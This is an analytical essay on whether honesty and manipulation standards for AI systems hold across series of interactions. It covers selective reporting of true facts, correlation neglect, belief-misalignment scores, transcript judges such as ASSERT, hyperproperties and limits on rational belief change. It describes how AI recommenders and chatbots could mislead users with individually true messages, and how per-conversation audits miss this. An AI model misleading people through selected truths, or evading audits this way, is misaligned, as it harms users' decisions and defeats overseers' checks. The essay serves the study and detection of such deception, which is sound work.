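Manipulation has no agreed definition, but we can test the parts that proposed definitions have in common. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Intent raises the problems just described. Each of the other three can be present in a series of interactions even if it is absent from every individual interaction.

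A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Suppose one video keeps a user watching for 20 minutes and has no further effect, while another keeps him for 15 minutes but makes him watch one minute more on every later day. A recommender that maximises today's viewing time picks the first video, but one that maximises the total over 30 days picks the second, because it loses 5 minutes today and gains 29 later. The sum of the thirty daily targets therefore gives an incentive to change his habits, even though no single day's target does. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about addiction, which no recommender can cause in one step.

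Short-term targets don't fully solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their systems. If they keep the versions that earn the most in the long run, they may select for long-term manipulation even though they trained every version on a short-term measure.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. In each conversation, the adviser's client knows that she is telling him about a report and that she would like to sell him the fund. He doesn't know how she picks the reports, and he can't tell from one conversation. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, since a person who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded. Tarsney disagrees, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still be swayed by it.

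Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm from Richens and others, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This has the same gap as intent. If the client loses money on the fund, the series of conversations harmed him, but no single conversation did, because he would have bought the fund without it. This definition also requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the person with how he was at the start would make every change suspect, including ordinary learning. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how people would have changed without the system, but that requires deciding what "without the system" means. For a recommender, it could mean random posts, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

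El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, define manipulation by its method. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade their decision-making. Rational persuasion instead influences people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Each of the adviser's reports is a relevant fact, so each conversation is rational persuasion, but together the reports misrepresent the evidence about the fund. Rational persuasion therefore fails closure. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged interaction allows persuasion "in small and sometimes unnoticeable increments".

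### What an informed person would endorse

Tarsney's own definitions work better. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, meaning that she has seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead her to a choice she would consider, under those conditions, worse than the one she would have made without the statement. Neither definition depends on what an AI system believes or intends. Both use the listener's informed judgement as the standard, so a developer can't justify misleading people by saying it is for their own good.

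For beliefs, this definition is closed under composition as long as the standard stays fixed. If no message moves a listener further from her informed view, she can't end up further from it than she began. The definition concerns what a statement *tends* to do, so the argument has to use averages. It still holds if no message increases the average distance, whatever came before it. The privacy theorems relied on a similar condition, that every mechanism is private for each possible history.

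Adequacy mostly follows as well. A listener may keep the errors she started with, but on average the messages haven't added to them.

This definition can class honest speakers as deceptive. If the client read all hundred reports, he would be almost certain that the fund is poor, since about 60 are unfavourable. Any favourable report moves him away from that view. An adviser who picks reports at random will still mention a favourable one about 40% of the time, and each of these would count as deceptive. Forbidding these reports would force her to hide evidence.

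We can avoid this by testing the policy at each step. A client who starts at 50% goes to 60% after a favourable report and to 40% after an unfavourable one. With the coin, his average confidence after the first conversation is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40%, or 48%, which is closer to the truth. With the selective adviser it is 0.64 × 60% + 0.36 × 40%, or 52.8%, which is further from the truth, so her policy fails in the first conversation, long before he is badly misled. The test requires an auditor to know how she chooses, because the two advisers may say the same thing that day.

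Choices are less straightforward. If a person's informed ranking of her options is fixed and consistent, and she endorses each step, then she also endorses the end point, because if the second option is no worse than the first, and the third is no worse than the second, the third is no worse than the first.

But suppose that someone increases her daily time with a companion app by ten minutes every month. Each month, with full information and time to reflect, she finds the increase acceptable. After three years she spends six hours a day with it, which she would have rejected at the outset. Her tastes may have changed along the way, so that she judged each increase by slightly different standards. Or each step may have been a little worse than the last, but by too little for her to object. If we could measure how much worse, the losses would add up like privacy losses, but a yes-or-no endorsement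 does not record them.

It therefore matters whether we count a person's endorsement from before or after the system has affected her. Carroll and colleagues mention that a recommender platform could ask users in advance how much time they want to spend on it next month, or ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking in advance holds the standard fixed but ignores anything the user has since learned. Asking afterwards takes account of what she has learned, but the system may have shaped her answer.

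Tarsney accepts that no one could run this test on people at scale. Evaluating even one model would take thousands of hours of human work, and companies produce many variants of each. Tarsney instead proposes training other AI systems to recognise misleading statements and add the missing context. In the adviser's case, such a system would have to know about the reports she left out.

### Changes in belief

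Abdulhai and colleagues compare the listener's beliefs with the facts directly. In their measure, called belief misalignment, the world consists of a number of facts, each true (1) or false (0), and the listener gives each a probability. Her error is the sum of the distances between the facts and her probabilities. If a house has no garage and a buyer is 80% sure that it has one, this adds 0.8 to her error. For a dialogue in which the speaker makes *n* utterances,

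> belief misalignment = (final error − initial error) / *n*

Let us leave out the division for a moment. If E₀ is the error before the dialogue and E₁, E₂ and so on are the errors after each utterance, then

> (E₁ − E₀) + (E₂ − E₁) + … + (Eₙ − Eₙ₋₁) = Eₙ − E₀

Every intermediate error appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the changes add up to exactly the final error minus the initial error. The same is true of whole conversations. If three of them raise a listener's error by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the series raises it by 0.6. This holds without assuming independence, even if each message depends on the replies.

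If no conversation raises a listener's error by more than *e*, then *k* conversations raise it by at most *ke*. With a limit of 0.01 on a single fact, fifty conversations can at worst lower a listener's confidence in the truth from 100% to 50%. However, the limit has to hold for whatever beliefs she brings to each conversation. Testing every conversation on a fresh listener, with no memory of the others, does not establish this. If the listener also changes her mind between conversations, the sum needs an extra term for each gap.

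The division by *n* removes this protection. If a speaker raises a listener's error from 0.2 to 0.9 over seven utterances, the score is 0.7/7, or 0.1. If the same rise takes 70 utterances, the score is 0.01. The listener ends up equally wrong, but the slower speaker's score is a tenth as high. With five facts, the highest possible score for a dialogue of 70 utterances is 5/70, or about 0.07. An auditor who flagged scores above 0.1 would pass such a dialogue even if the speaker had reversed all the listener's beliefs.

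The divided score still satisfies closure, for the same reason that falsehood rates do. If every conversation scores at most 0.01, so does the series. But this bound no longer limits how wrong the listener can become. Dividing the score could also distort training, because a model can keep its score low by adding harmless remarks.

Abdulhai and colleagues rescale their measures to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. The division cancels out if they scale each dialogue by the highest score possible at its length, but not if they use one range for all dialogues.

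Even without the division, the definition is not fully adequate. A buyer who learns the truth about a laptop's processor but is misled about its touchscreen may have the same total error as before. Tracking each fact separately would prevent this. Errors can also cancel over time. If a seller misleads a buyer on Monday and corrects the error on Friday, the total change is zero, but the buyer may have bought the laptop on Wednesday.

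Another of their measures, deceptive regret, adds up the size of every change in belief, so later changes cannot cancel earlier ones. But it counts learning the truth the same as being misled.

The researchers tested eight language models, all now old, from several developers in four kinds of dialogue. A seller invited a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advised a patient, a charity worker asked for a donation, and two agents bargained over a set of items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs, so the results concern simulated listeners.

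| Dialogue | Falsehood count | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| House viewing | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Charity | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Bargaining | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The charity dialogues had the fewest false statements but the highest belief misalignment, and the reverse was true of the bargaining dialogues. Scores varied widely within each task, so the exact order may not be reliable. Still, a developer who counted false statements would have focused on the wrong task. The falsehood count also correlated less strongly with human ratings of deceptiveness (0.61) than belief misalignment did.

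They then trained a small Llama model on the house-viewing task, with a penalty for belief misalignment at the end of each dialogue. Its misalignment score was 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the ordinary instruction-tuned version's 0.49. Its task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, though the researchers describe this as no significant sacrifice. A much larger Llama model that they only prompted to be truthful had a misalignment score of 0.75, the worst in the comparison. Training on the outcome of a dialogue therefore looks more promising than asking for truthful statements, but the experiment covered one task and did not follow a listener from one dialogue to the next.

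### Whole dialogues

Other definitions apply to the dialogue as a whole. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception for a single signal and separately for a sequence. A signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to take an action that benefits, or could benefit, the signaller, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the signaller's. A sequence is "sustained deception" if the receiver's beliefs persistently diverge from the truth in a way that benefits, or could benefit, the signaller.

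The definition of a deceptive signal uses the signaller's belief as its standard, while the definition of sustained deception uses the truth, and this difference alone breaks closure. Suppose that a shop's chatbot has the wrong product data and, as far as its behaviour shows, believes that a heater is waterproof. Over several messages, it convinces a customer of this, and she buys the heater. Her belief matches the chatbot's, so no signal is deceptive. But her belief is false throughout and helps the chatbot make a sale, so the sequence is sustained deception.

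Closure would fail even with a single standard, because of the word "persistently". If it means for ten messages in a row, a customer could be wrong for the last six messages of one conversation and the first six of the next. The two conversations together would contain sustained deception, even though neither would on its own. The survey does not set a number, so we also cannot calculate how the guarantee weakens.

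The audit method *ASSERT* uses a more detailed standard, material misrepresentation. A system materially misrepresents something when it commits itself to a claim that conflicts with a set of reference documents, or goes beyond what they support, in a way that could affect the user's decisions. It can do this through a statement, an implication or an omission. The judge model applies ten criteria to the whole transcript. Six forbid behaviour such as inventing evidence or gradually giving in to pressure over several turns, and four require behaviour such as admitting uncertainty. A transcript passes only if it meets every criterion that applies, and a later correction does not cancel an earlier misrepresentation. The seller who corrected himself on Friday would therefore fail, although the buyer's total error had not changed.

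Each transcript can still pass on its own when the series misleads the user. Suppose a system tells a manager on Monday that her project can't be approved until the safety review is finished. On Friday, in a new conversation, she asks whether the review is finished, and the system correctly says yes. She concludes that the project can now be approved, but it failed the review. The omission is obvious only to an auditor who has both transcripts, because Friday's alone shows a correct answer to a narrow question.

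The result also depends on the judge. In the study's main test, GPT-5.5 held 120 conversations of six turns each with a simulated user. As judges, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of the transcripts, GPT-5.5 passed 82% and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. The first two had similar pass rates, but they disagreed about 26 transcripts and agreed on only ten failures.

The judge's mistakes accumulate too. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly failing an honest transcript on each criterion, and these errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 18% of honest transcripts on at least one of ten criteria. A longer list of criteria therefore makes a system look worse even if its behaviour stays the same.

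### Courses of dealing

Consumer law has a standard that applies to the whole relationship. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission asks whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, and whether it matters to the consumer's decisions. The commission considers the net impression of an entire advertisement, transaction or course of dealing, and need not prove intent. The adviser's fifty conversations are a course of dealing, so the accuracy of the adviser's statements would be no defence if together they left a misleading impression. This standard comes close to adequacy for a reasonable consumer, but it lacks closure because each part may leave a fair impression when the whole does not.

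The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion may be the objective or only the effect. The technique must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a 2023 draft of the Act, and the final 2024 version keeps the draft's main elements.

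"Materially", "appreciably" and "significant" are thresholds, and many small influences can each stay below a threshold that they exceed together. Under a recital, which guides the interpretation of the Act, harm includes harm that accumulates over time. Lawyers could argue that impairment should be treated the same way, but the recital's wording covers only harm.

AI developers' own rules also prohibit more than literal falsehoods. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, prohibits intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec prohibits, by default, misleading users, including by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Both rules would forbid the adviser's policy. But both depend on intent, and a model without access to its earlier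 conversations with a user can't tell whether a true statement it makes now would combine with earlier ones to mislead that user.

### Theorems and verdicts

None of these works proves a composition theorem for its definition of deception or manipulation, though someone may have published one elsewhere. *FormalJudge* (2026), a system for overseeing AI agents, has a "formal composition logic", but this logic combines facts into a verdict. For instance, an agent has concealed a tool failure if the tool returned an error and the agent gave a substantive answer without disclosing the error. This makes each verdict precise and easy to check, but it doesn't establish what follows for a series of interactions when every verdict is favourable.

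The closest result to a composition theorem is that the total change in a listener's beliefs is the sum of the changes from each conversation, which can be proved in one line. Applying it requires a limit on how much each conversation can raise the listener's error, whatever she already believes.

| Definition | Unit | Closure | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No falsehoods or lies | Statement | Yes, without loss | No |
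| No intentional deception (2023 definition) | Choice or policy | No, if applied to one choice at a time | Only for intentional deception |
| No manipulation (Carroll and colleagues) | Pattern of influence | No | Depends on which of the four parts the definition includes |
| Informed endorsement (Tarsney) | Statement of any length | Yes, if the standard is fixed and each step passes for every history | Yes on average, but old errors may remain |
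| Belief misalignment, undivided | Change in error | Yes, changes add exactly | Mostly, but gains on one fact can hide losses on another |
| Belief misalignment, per utterance | Average change in error | Yes, as an average | No, because slow drift scores low |
| No sustained deception (*AI Deception*) | Sequence of signals | No | Only where the speaker could benefit |
| *ASSERT* criteria | Transcript | No | Largely, but judges disagree |
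| Net impression | Course of dealing | No | Yes, for a reasonable consumer |

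## Can messages that are honest one by one mislead together?

Yes, a speaker can mislead with such messages in at least two ways. She can choose which true facts to report, as the adviser does. She can also coordinate several messages, each as reliable as the listener thinks, so that most of them are often wrong at the same time.

### Selection

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a fund is good or poor. In each round, a speaker sees two independent facts, each of which points to the right answer with probability 0.6. She truthfully reports one of them, choosing one that points to the wrong answer whenever she can. The adviser does this when the fund is poor.

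Like the adviser's client, the listener hears a misleading fact in 64% of rounds, and one that points to the right answer in the other 36%. A naive listener reasons correctly but from a wrong idea of how the speaker chooses. This one thinks that she picks a fact at random, so he multiplies his odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever answer the fact supports. In natural logarithms, that is a step of 0.405. His average movement towards the wrong answer in each round is

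> 0.64 × 0.405 − 0.36 × 0.405 ≈ 0.114

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so a listener who starts at 50% reaches 99% confidence in the wrong answer after about 40 rounds. The exact time varies by chance, with about half of such listeners at least 99% sure of the wrong answer after 40 rounds and about 96% after 100. Hearing more facts makes the error worse because each round moves the listener, on average, toward the wrong answer.

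An informed listener, who knows the speaker's policy, learns the truth from the same facts. For a client who knows how the adviser picks reports, a favourable one multiplies the odds that the fund is good by 0.84/0.64, as calculated earlier, which adds 0.27 to their logarithm. An unfavourable report multiplies them by 0.16/0.36, which subtracts 0.81. If the fund is poor, the average change in each round is

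> 0.64 × 0.27 − 0.36 × 0.81 ≈ −0.12

The informed client becomes 99% sure that the fund is poor after about 39 rounds, about when the naive client becomes sure that it is good. After an average series of fifty conversations, each is 99.7% sure of his conclusion.

The informed client learns faster from this adviser than from one who picks reports at random. Random reports would move him towards the truth by only 0.08 a round, so he would need about 57 rounds. An unfavourable report from the selective adviser is stronger evidence, because she mentions one only when both reports in the pair are unfavourable.

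He loses this advantage if she has many reports to choose from. At the average rates, the two clients need the following numbers of rounds when the fund is poor.

| Reports to choose from | Naive client is 99% sure the fund is good | Informed client is 99% sure the fund is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 20 | 37 |
| 5 | 13 | 50 |
| 10 | 11 | 247 |

With ten reports, the adviser has at least one favourable one 99.4% of the time even if the fund is poor, so the informed client learns almost nothing from hearing one. He also has to know how many reports she sees. If he thought she was choosing from two when she had ten, he would become 99% sure the fund was good after about 17 rounds.

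*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to selectively disclosed evidence. A sender saw several pieces of evidence about a hidden number and could disclose one of them, or in some versions up to three. The sender wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible, whatever the truth, but could not invent evidence. Receivers knew how much evidence the sender had. They were more sceptical when the sender had 50 pieces to choose from than when the sender had little choice, but their guesses were still too high.

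When senders withheld evidence without replacing it, receivers made mistakes about as large as those caused by selection, but selection did more damage overall because senders used it far more often. A minority of senders seemed averse to deception and did not disclose their most favourable evidence when the true number was low. Each receiver responded to only one message, so the experiment doesn't show how such errors build up over a long series of messages.

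The researchers doubt that regulators could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is harder to detect than silence. Requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of facts would also achieve little when senders have many facts to choose from.

AI systems can mislead others with true messages or be misled by them. The truthful chatbot that Chandra and colleagues simulated misled its users with "carefully-selected truths". *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how feeds of individually true posts can lead language-model agents to unsupported conclusions.

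### Coordination

The naive client overestimates how much each favourable report tells him. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) study a listener who knows exactly how reliable each message is. His only error is correlation neglect, which means treating related messages as if they were independent pieces of evidence.

They prove that a speaker with enough messages can give this listener almost any belief in any situation. She picks a target belief for each possible state of the world, which may be true in some states and false in others. She can then design the messages so that, as their number grows, the probability that the listener's belief is as close as she likes to the target approaches one.

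In their example, a question has two equally likely answers, and the speaker wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident in the wrong one. With one message, she succeeds at most a third of the time, because a message can make an undecided listener that confident in an answer only if the answer is right at least two-thirds of the times the message is sent.

With three messages of the same reliability, she misleads the listener half the time. In half of all cases, she arranges for all three to point to the right answer. In the other half, only one does. Each message is then right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔, as the listener expects. But when two messages point to the wrong answer, he lets the right message cancel one of them, and the other makes him two-thirds confident in the wrong answer.

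With ten messages that are each right 60% of the time, she misleads the listener in two cases out of three. All ten messages are right in the remaining third, while six are wrong and four are right in the cases where she misleads him. The two extra wrong messages multiply his odds on the wrong answer by 1.5², or 2.25, which makes him 69% confident in it.

At 60% reliability, the speaker can send an average of four wrong messages in every ten. She needs six to mislead the listener, so she can do it in two-thirds (4/6) of cases if she sends no wrong messages in the others. The last two rows of the table apply the same construction to longer series.

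| Messages | Reliability of each | Pattern that misleads | How often the speaker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 1 wrong | 33% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 2 wrong, 1 right | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 6 wrong, 4 right | 67% |
| 100 | 53% | 53 wrong, 47 right | 89% |
| 10,000 | 50.3% | 5,029 wrong, 4,971 right | 98.8% |

Longer series help the speaker through an effect that Levy and colleagues call amplification. In a large number of independent messages, the share that points each way should be close to its average, so the listener treats a small deviation as strong evidence. With 10,000 messages, a surplus of 58 makes him two-thirds confident, and a surplus of 384 would make him 99% confident. The speaker can therefore use messages that are wrong almost half the time.

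Amplification alone would not let her succeed more than half the time. If she sends copies of a single message, they are all right or all wrong together, and the message has to be right more often than not. With two copies of a message that is right 58.6% of the time, she succeeds only when it is wrong, which is 41.4% of the time. To do better, she needs negative correlation, meaning that messages pointing one way tend to come with messages pointing the other way. When she misleads the listener with ten messages, she includes four right ones, so she can use more wrong messages on other occasions.

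A speaker who wants listeners to believe the same thing whatever the truth, as a salesperson does, can mislead them just by having one message repeated. Suppose that a client thinks there is a 20% chance that a fund is good and will buy it if his confidence reaches 50%. An analyst recommends every good fund and some of the poor ones. To persuade the client, a single recommendation must multiply his odds that the fund is good by 4, so the analyst can recommend at most 25% of poor funds. But if ten newsletters repeat the recommendation and the client takes them for ten independent analyses, the analyst can recommend 87% of poor funds and the client will still buy.

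Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2021), in *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, model correlation neglect in political campaigns. Each strategist coordinates several outlets, and every outlet is as accurate as voters expect. Their example is the British campaign to leave the European Union, in which voters heard from both "Vote Leave" and "BeLeave" and probably did not know how closely the two groups were working together. In the model, two competing campaigns would reveal the truth to undecided voters who understood the correlations, but undecided voters who neglect them choose the wrong side more often as each campaign gains more outlets.

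An auditor who checked the reliability of each message on its own would find nothing wrong. In the ten-message example, any one message moves an undecided listener towards the truth on average. The auditor would find the problem by testing each message against every possible history, as the closure of Tarsney's definition required. In the three-message example, if the first two messages disagree, the third always points to the wrong answer.

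An auditor who looked only at average beliefs could also miss the problem. In the three-message example, the listener's average confidence in the truth rises from 50% to 61%, because he becomes 89% sure of it whenever all three messages are right. With 100 messages, the average falls to 40%.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The listener completely ignores correlation between messages, and the speaker can send any number of them and fix in advance how they will vary together. They cite experiments in which people neglect correlation, but people may also notice some of it, a case the theorem does not cover.

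In the three- and ten-message examples, a listener who knew how the speaker coordinates her messages would learn the truth with certainty by counting the messages for "good". With three messages, one or three support the right answer, so a count of one or three means the fund is good, and a count of none or two means it is poor. With ten messages, a count of four or ten means the fund is good, and a count of none or six means it is poor.

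### The same transcript from two speakers

Suppose an auditor reads the transcript of the adviser's fifty conversations, which contains 32 favourable reports and 18 unfavourable ones. A selective adviser with a poor fund would typically produce a transcript like this, but so would an impartial adviser with a good fund, who would mention 30 favourable reports on average. The selective adviser is only 18% more likely to produce this exact transcript. It therefore hardly helps the auditor tell the two advisers apart, even though only the selective adviser's client has a false belief.

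Longer transcripts would help distinguish the two advisers, but only slowly, because the selective adviser mentions favourable reports 64% of the time and the impartial one 60%. But some good funds might receive favourable reports 64% of the time. An impartial adviser selling one of these would produce every possible transcript with the same probability as the selective adviser, so no number of transcripts could tell them apart.

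Knowing that the fund is poor helps, but it doesn't settle the matter either. An impartial adviser would mention 32 or more favourable reports about a poor fund in only about one series in 2,000. Her client would then be just as wrong as the selective adviser's client, but through bad luck. Whether a series of true messages is misleading therefore depends on the speaker's policy, so no test of the transcript alone can determine it.

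An auditor who can also see the reports the adviser left out learns much more. About half of the pairs contain one favourable and one unfavourable report. The selective adviser always mentions the favourable report from these mixed pairs, whereas an adviser who tosses a coin mentions it half the time. The coin-tosser has less than a 1% chance of mentioning the favourable report in all of seven mixed pairs, and an auditor would need about 15 conversations to see that many. Developers therefore need to record what a system could have said, as well as what it did say, to make selection detectable.

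### Hyperproperties

Computer security researchers call requirements like this hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) starts from traces, which are records of single executions of a system. A trace property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in the set. "The system never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property. So is "contains no false statement", since an auditor can check each transcript separately.

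A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by all the execution traces it can produce. One example is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all executions. Whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how slow the others are, so nobody can check the limit by judging each execution on its own.

Impartiality is not a trace property either, even if the traces include the reports that the adviser left out. An adviser who tosses a coin could mention either report from any pair, so they could have any series of conversations that the selective adviser can have. Any rule that accepts all of the coin-tosser's traces must therefore accept all of the selective adviser's too. The statistical test with mixed pairs avoids this problem only because it allows a small chance that an impartial adviser will fail.

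Clarkson and Schneider give a similar example about secrets. A program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nobody can predict which. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A second version always outputs the secret bit. It does only what the first version could have done, but it reveals the secret. Programmers call it a refinement of the first, because it permits only some of the original behaviour. Refinement never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty.

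Training a language model can have the same effect. Suppose a company approves several honest replies to each question, then trains its model to give whichever approved reply sells the most. Every reply still meets the company's standard, but the model now selects replies the way the adviser does.

### Noninterference

Noninterference, a much-studied hyperproperty, requires that the actions of users with access to secrets do not affect what other users observe. To check one execution, an auditor has to compare it with one without those actions. Impartiality requires a similar comparison, between the report the adviser mentioned and the one she would have mentioned if the contents of the two reports had been different.

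Such guarantees do not always survive when engineers connect one secure system to another, a problem McCullough (1988) studied in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996) explain why with a small example in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*. They use a version of the guarantee for unpredictable systems, which requires anything the public observes to be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

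System A sends and receives any number of secret messages, then sends the public message "stop" and announces whether the number of secret messages was odd or even. The announcement reveals nothing about the messages A received, because A also sends secret messages at unpredictable times. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it. Each system is secure on its own.

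Engineers connect systems A and B so that every secret message A sends goes to B and every secret message B sends goes to A. Both systems count these shared messages. If A publicly outputs "odd" and B publicly outputs "even", at least one secret message must have come from outside. The public learns something about the secret inputs from the two outputs together, though neither is informative alone. Similarly, a listener can form a false belief after hearing messages that are each harmless.

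In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) worked out which ways of connecting systems are safe. One form of noninterference survives when two systems run side by side or when the output of one becomes the input of the other. It can fail when the second system also sends output back to the first, even if neither system leaks anything on its own. McLean calls this feedback "the culprit" in McCullough's counterexample. McLean also notes that Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's well-known composition principle does not apply to such guarantees because it covers only trace properties.

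Conversations also involve feedback, so McLean's theorems are another reason to test definitions of honesty on series of messages that adapt to earlier replies. The theorems concern secrecy, so they do not prove that definitions of honesty fail in the same way.

Some stronger guarantees do compose. One, restrictiveness, requires roughly that a secret message never changes how a system responds to later public messages. System B violates this because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes what B announces afterwards. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems in any way, even with feedback, produces another restrictive system. Their proof depends on the requirement applying whatever came before, as the condition in the privacy theorems does.

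McLean proposes a simpler guarantee, separability, which requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public history. It also still holds under feedback, but it suits only systems in which public events cannot affect secret ones.

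## Is a listener who reasons perfectly protected?

The adviser's informed client learned the truth from the same reports that misled the naive one, because he knew how she chose them. If a listener knows the speaker's policy and updates correctly, their beliefs can go wrong only within certain limits. These limits stay the same however many messages the listener receives, even if some are lies. But they apply only to beliefs, and the speaker can still have considerable influence on the listener's decisions.

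### Beliefs without drift

Suppose the informed client starts out 50% confident that the fund is good. The adviser mentions a favourable report 84% of the time if the fund is good and 64% of the time if it is poor, so he expects to hear one with probability 74%. It would raise his confidence to 56.8%, and an unfavourable report would lower it to 30.8%. His average confidence after the conversation is therefore

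> 0.74 × 56.8% + 0.26 × 30.8% ≈ 50%

which is where he started. The same holds for every listener who knows the speaker's policy: the average of her possible posteriors equals her prior. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

The naive client's confidence does drift. It goes to 60% after a favourable report and 40% otherwise. Because he hears a favourable report 74% of the time, his confidence averages 54.8% after one conversation.

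These averages cover both good and poor funds. The informed client's confidence that the fund is good falls to 47.4% on average when the fund is poor and rises to 52.6% when it is good. In general, messages don't lower an informed listener's confidence in the truth on average, because the messages that raise her confidence in a claim are more common when the claim is true.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a person can rationally predict which way her beliefs will change, while *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view that she cannot. Dorst's argument relies on ambiguous evidence. Someone who looks for a flaw in an argument and finds one has learned something clear, but if she finds none, she may have missed it. On his account, each update in a series can be expected to make her more accurate, yet the series as a whole can push her beliefs in a predictable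 direction. If he is right, improvements in accuracy do not always add up to an overall improvement, even for rational people. The results below assume the standard view.

### How much beliefs can move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a limit on how much a perfect reasoner changes her mind. They measure her uncertainty about a claim by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her confidence in it. This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero when she is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in her confidence and adding up the squares. For any series of messages,

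> expected movement = initial uncertainty − expected final uncertainty

If one message changes her belief from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′). The average of *p*′ is *p*, so this difference averages zero at every step and so over the whole series.

In one example, someone watches two coin tosses and wonders whether both will come up heads. Her confidence starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to zero or 100%, a movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

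Uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so the expected movement is at most *p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 1/4. The typical (root mean square) change per message is therefore at most 5 percentage points over 100 messages and half a point over 10,000.

The sum of the unsquared changes has no such limit. Suppose a listener's confidence starts at 50% and rises or falls by one percentage point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches zero or 100%. This takes 2,500 steps on average. The squared changes then add up to 0.25, which equals the limit, but the unsquared changes add up to 2,500 percentage points. With steps of a tenth of a point, they would add up to 25,000. The deceptive regret that Abdulhai and colleagues measure is also a sum of unsquared changes, so it can become very large even when the listener reasons perfectly and nobody is trying to mislead them.

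An auditor who doesn't know the truth can still use the limit to test how someone reasons. For a perfect reasoner who starts at 50%, the movement exceeds 5 at most 5% of the time, and Augenblick and Rabin lower this threshold to about 2.07. They also examined forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by over 3,000 people. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, so even people who forecast regularly depart from the ideal.

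The test is poor at detecting someone like the adviser. A naive client who hears twelve favourable reports in a row goes from 50% to over 99% with a movement of only 0.03. A perfect reasoner's confidence can also rise steadily in small steps. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, every day without one makes victory slightly more likely. One client's slow rise to certainty is therefore no evidence that anyone misled him. An auditor could learn more from many clients. For 200 independent perfect reasoners who start at 50% and end up certain, the total movement averages 50 and lies between 14.6 and 85.4 with at least 95% probability. Augenblick and Rabin note that, even with many clients, other tests are better at detecting drift towards one particular answer.

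### The chance of becoming certain of a falsehood

A third limit concerns how often a perfect reasoner becomes nearly certain of something false. Suppose that the fund is poor, and consider the odds that the informed client gives to the false claim that it is good. A favourable report multiplies them by 0.84/0.64 and arrives with probability 0.64. An unfavourable report multiplies them by 0.16/0.36 and arrives with probability 0.36. The average factor is

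> 0.64 × (0.84/0.64) + 0.36 × (0.16/0.36) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1

The probabilities for a poor fund cancel out, leaving the probabilities of the same messages if the fund were good, which must add up to 1. This works for any speaker, set of messages and history, if the listener has the probabilities right. The odds she gives to a falsehood may rise in a particular conversation, but they do not rise on average.

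The naive client uses factors of 1.5 and 1/1.5, so his average factor is 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 0.67, or 1.2. After fifty conversations, his odds on the falsehood have grown by an average factor of over 9,000.

Now take a large group of informed listeners who each start at even odds on a falsehood, and suppose that each stops listening if she ever becomes 99% sure of it, which means odds of 99. Stopping does not change the group's average odds, because the later messages would not have changed them on average either. The average therefore remains 1. If a share *q* of the listeners reach 99%, they alone contribute at least 99*q* to the average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. So 99*q* is at most 1, and *q* is at most 1/99, or about 1%. For other starting points and thresholds,

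> chance of ever reaching odds *x* on a falsehood ≤ starting odds / *x*

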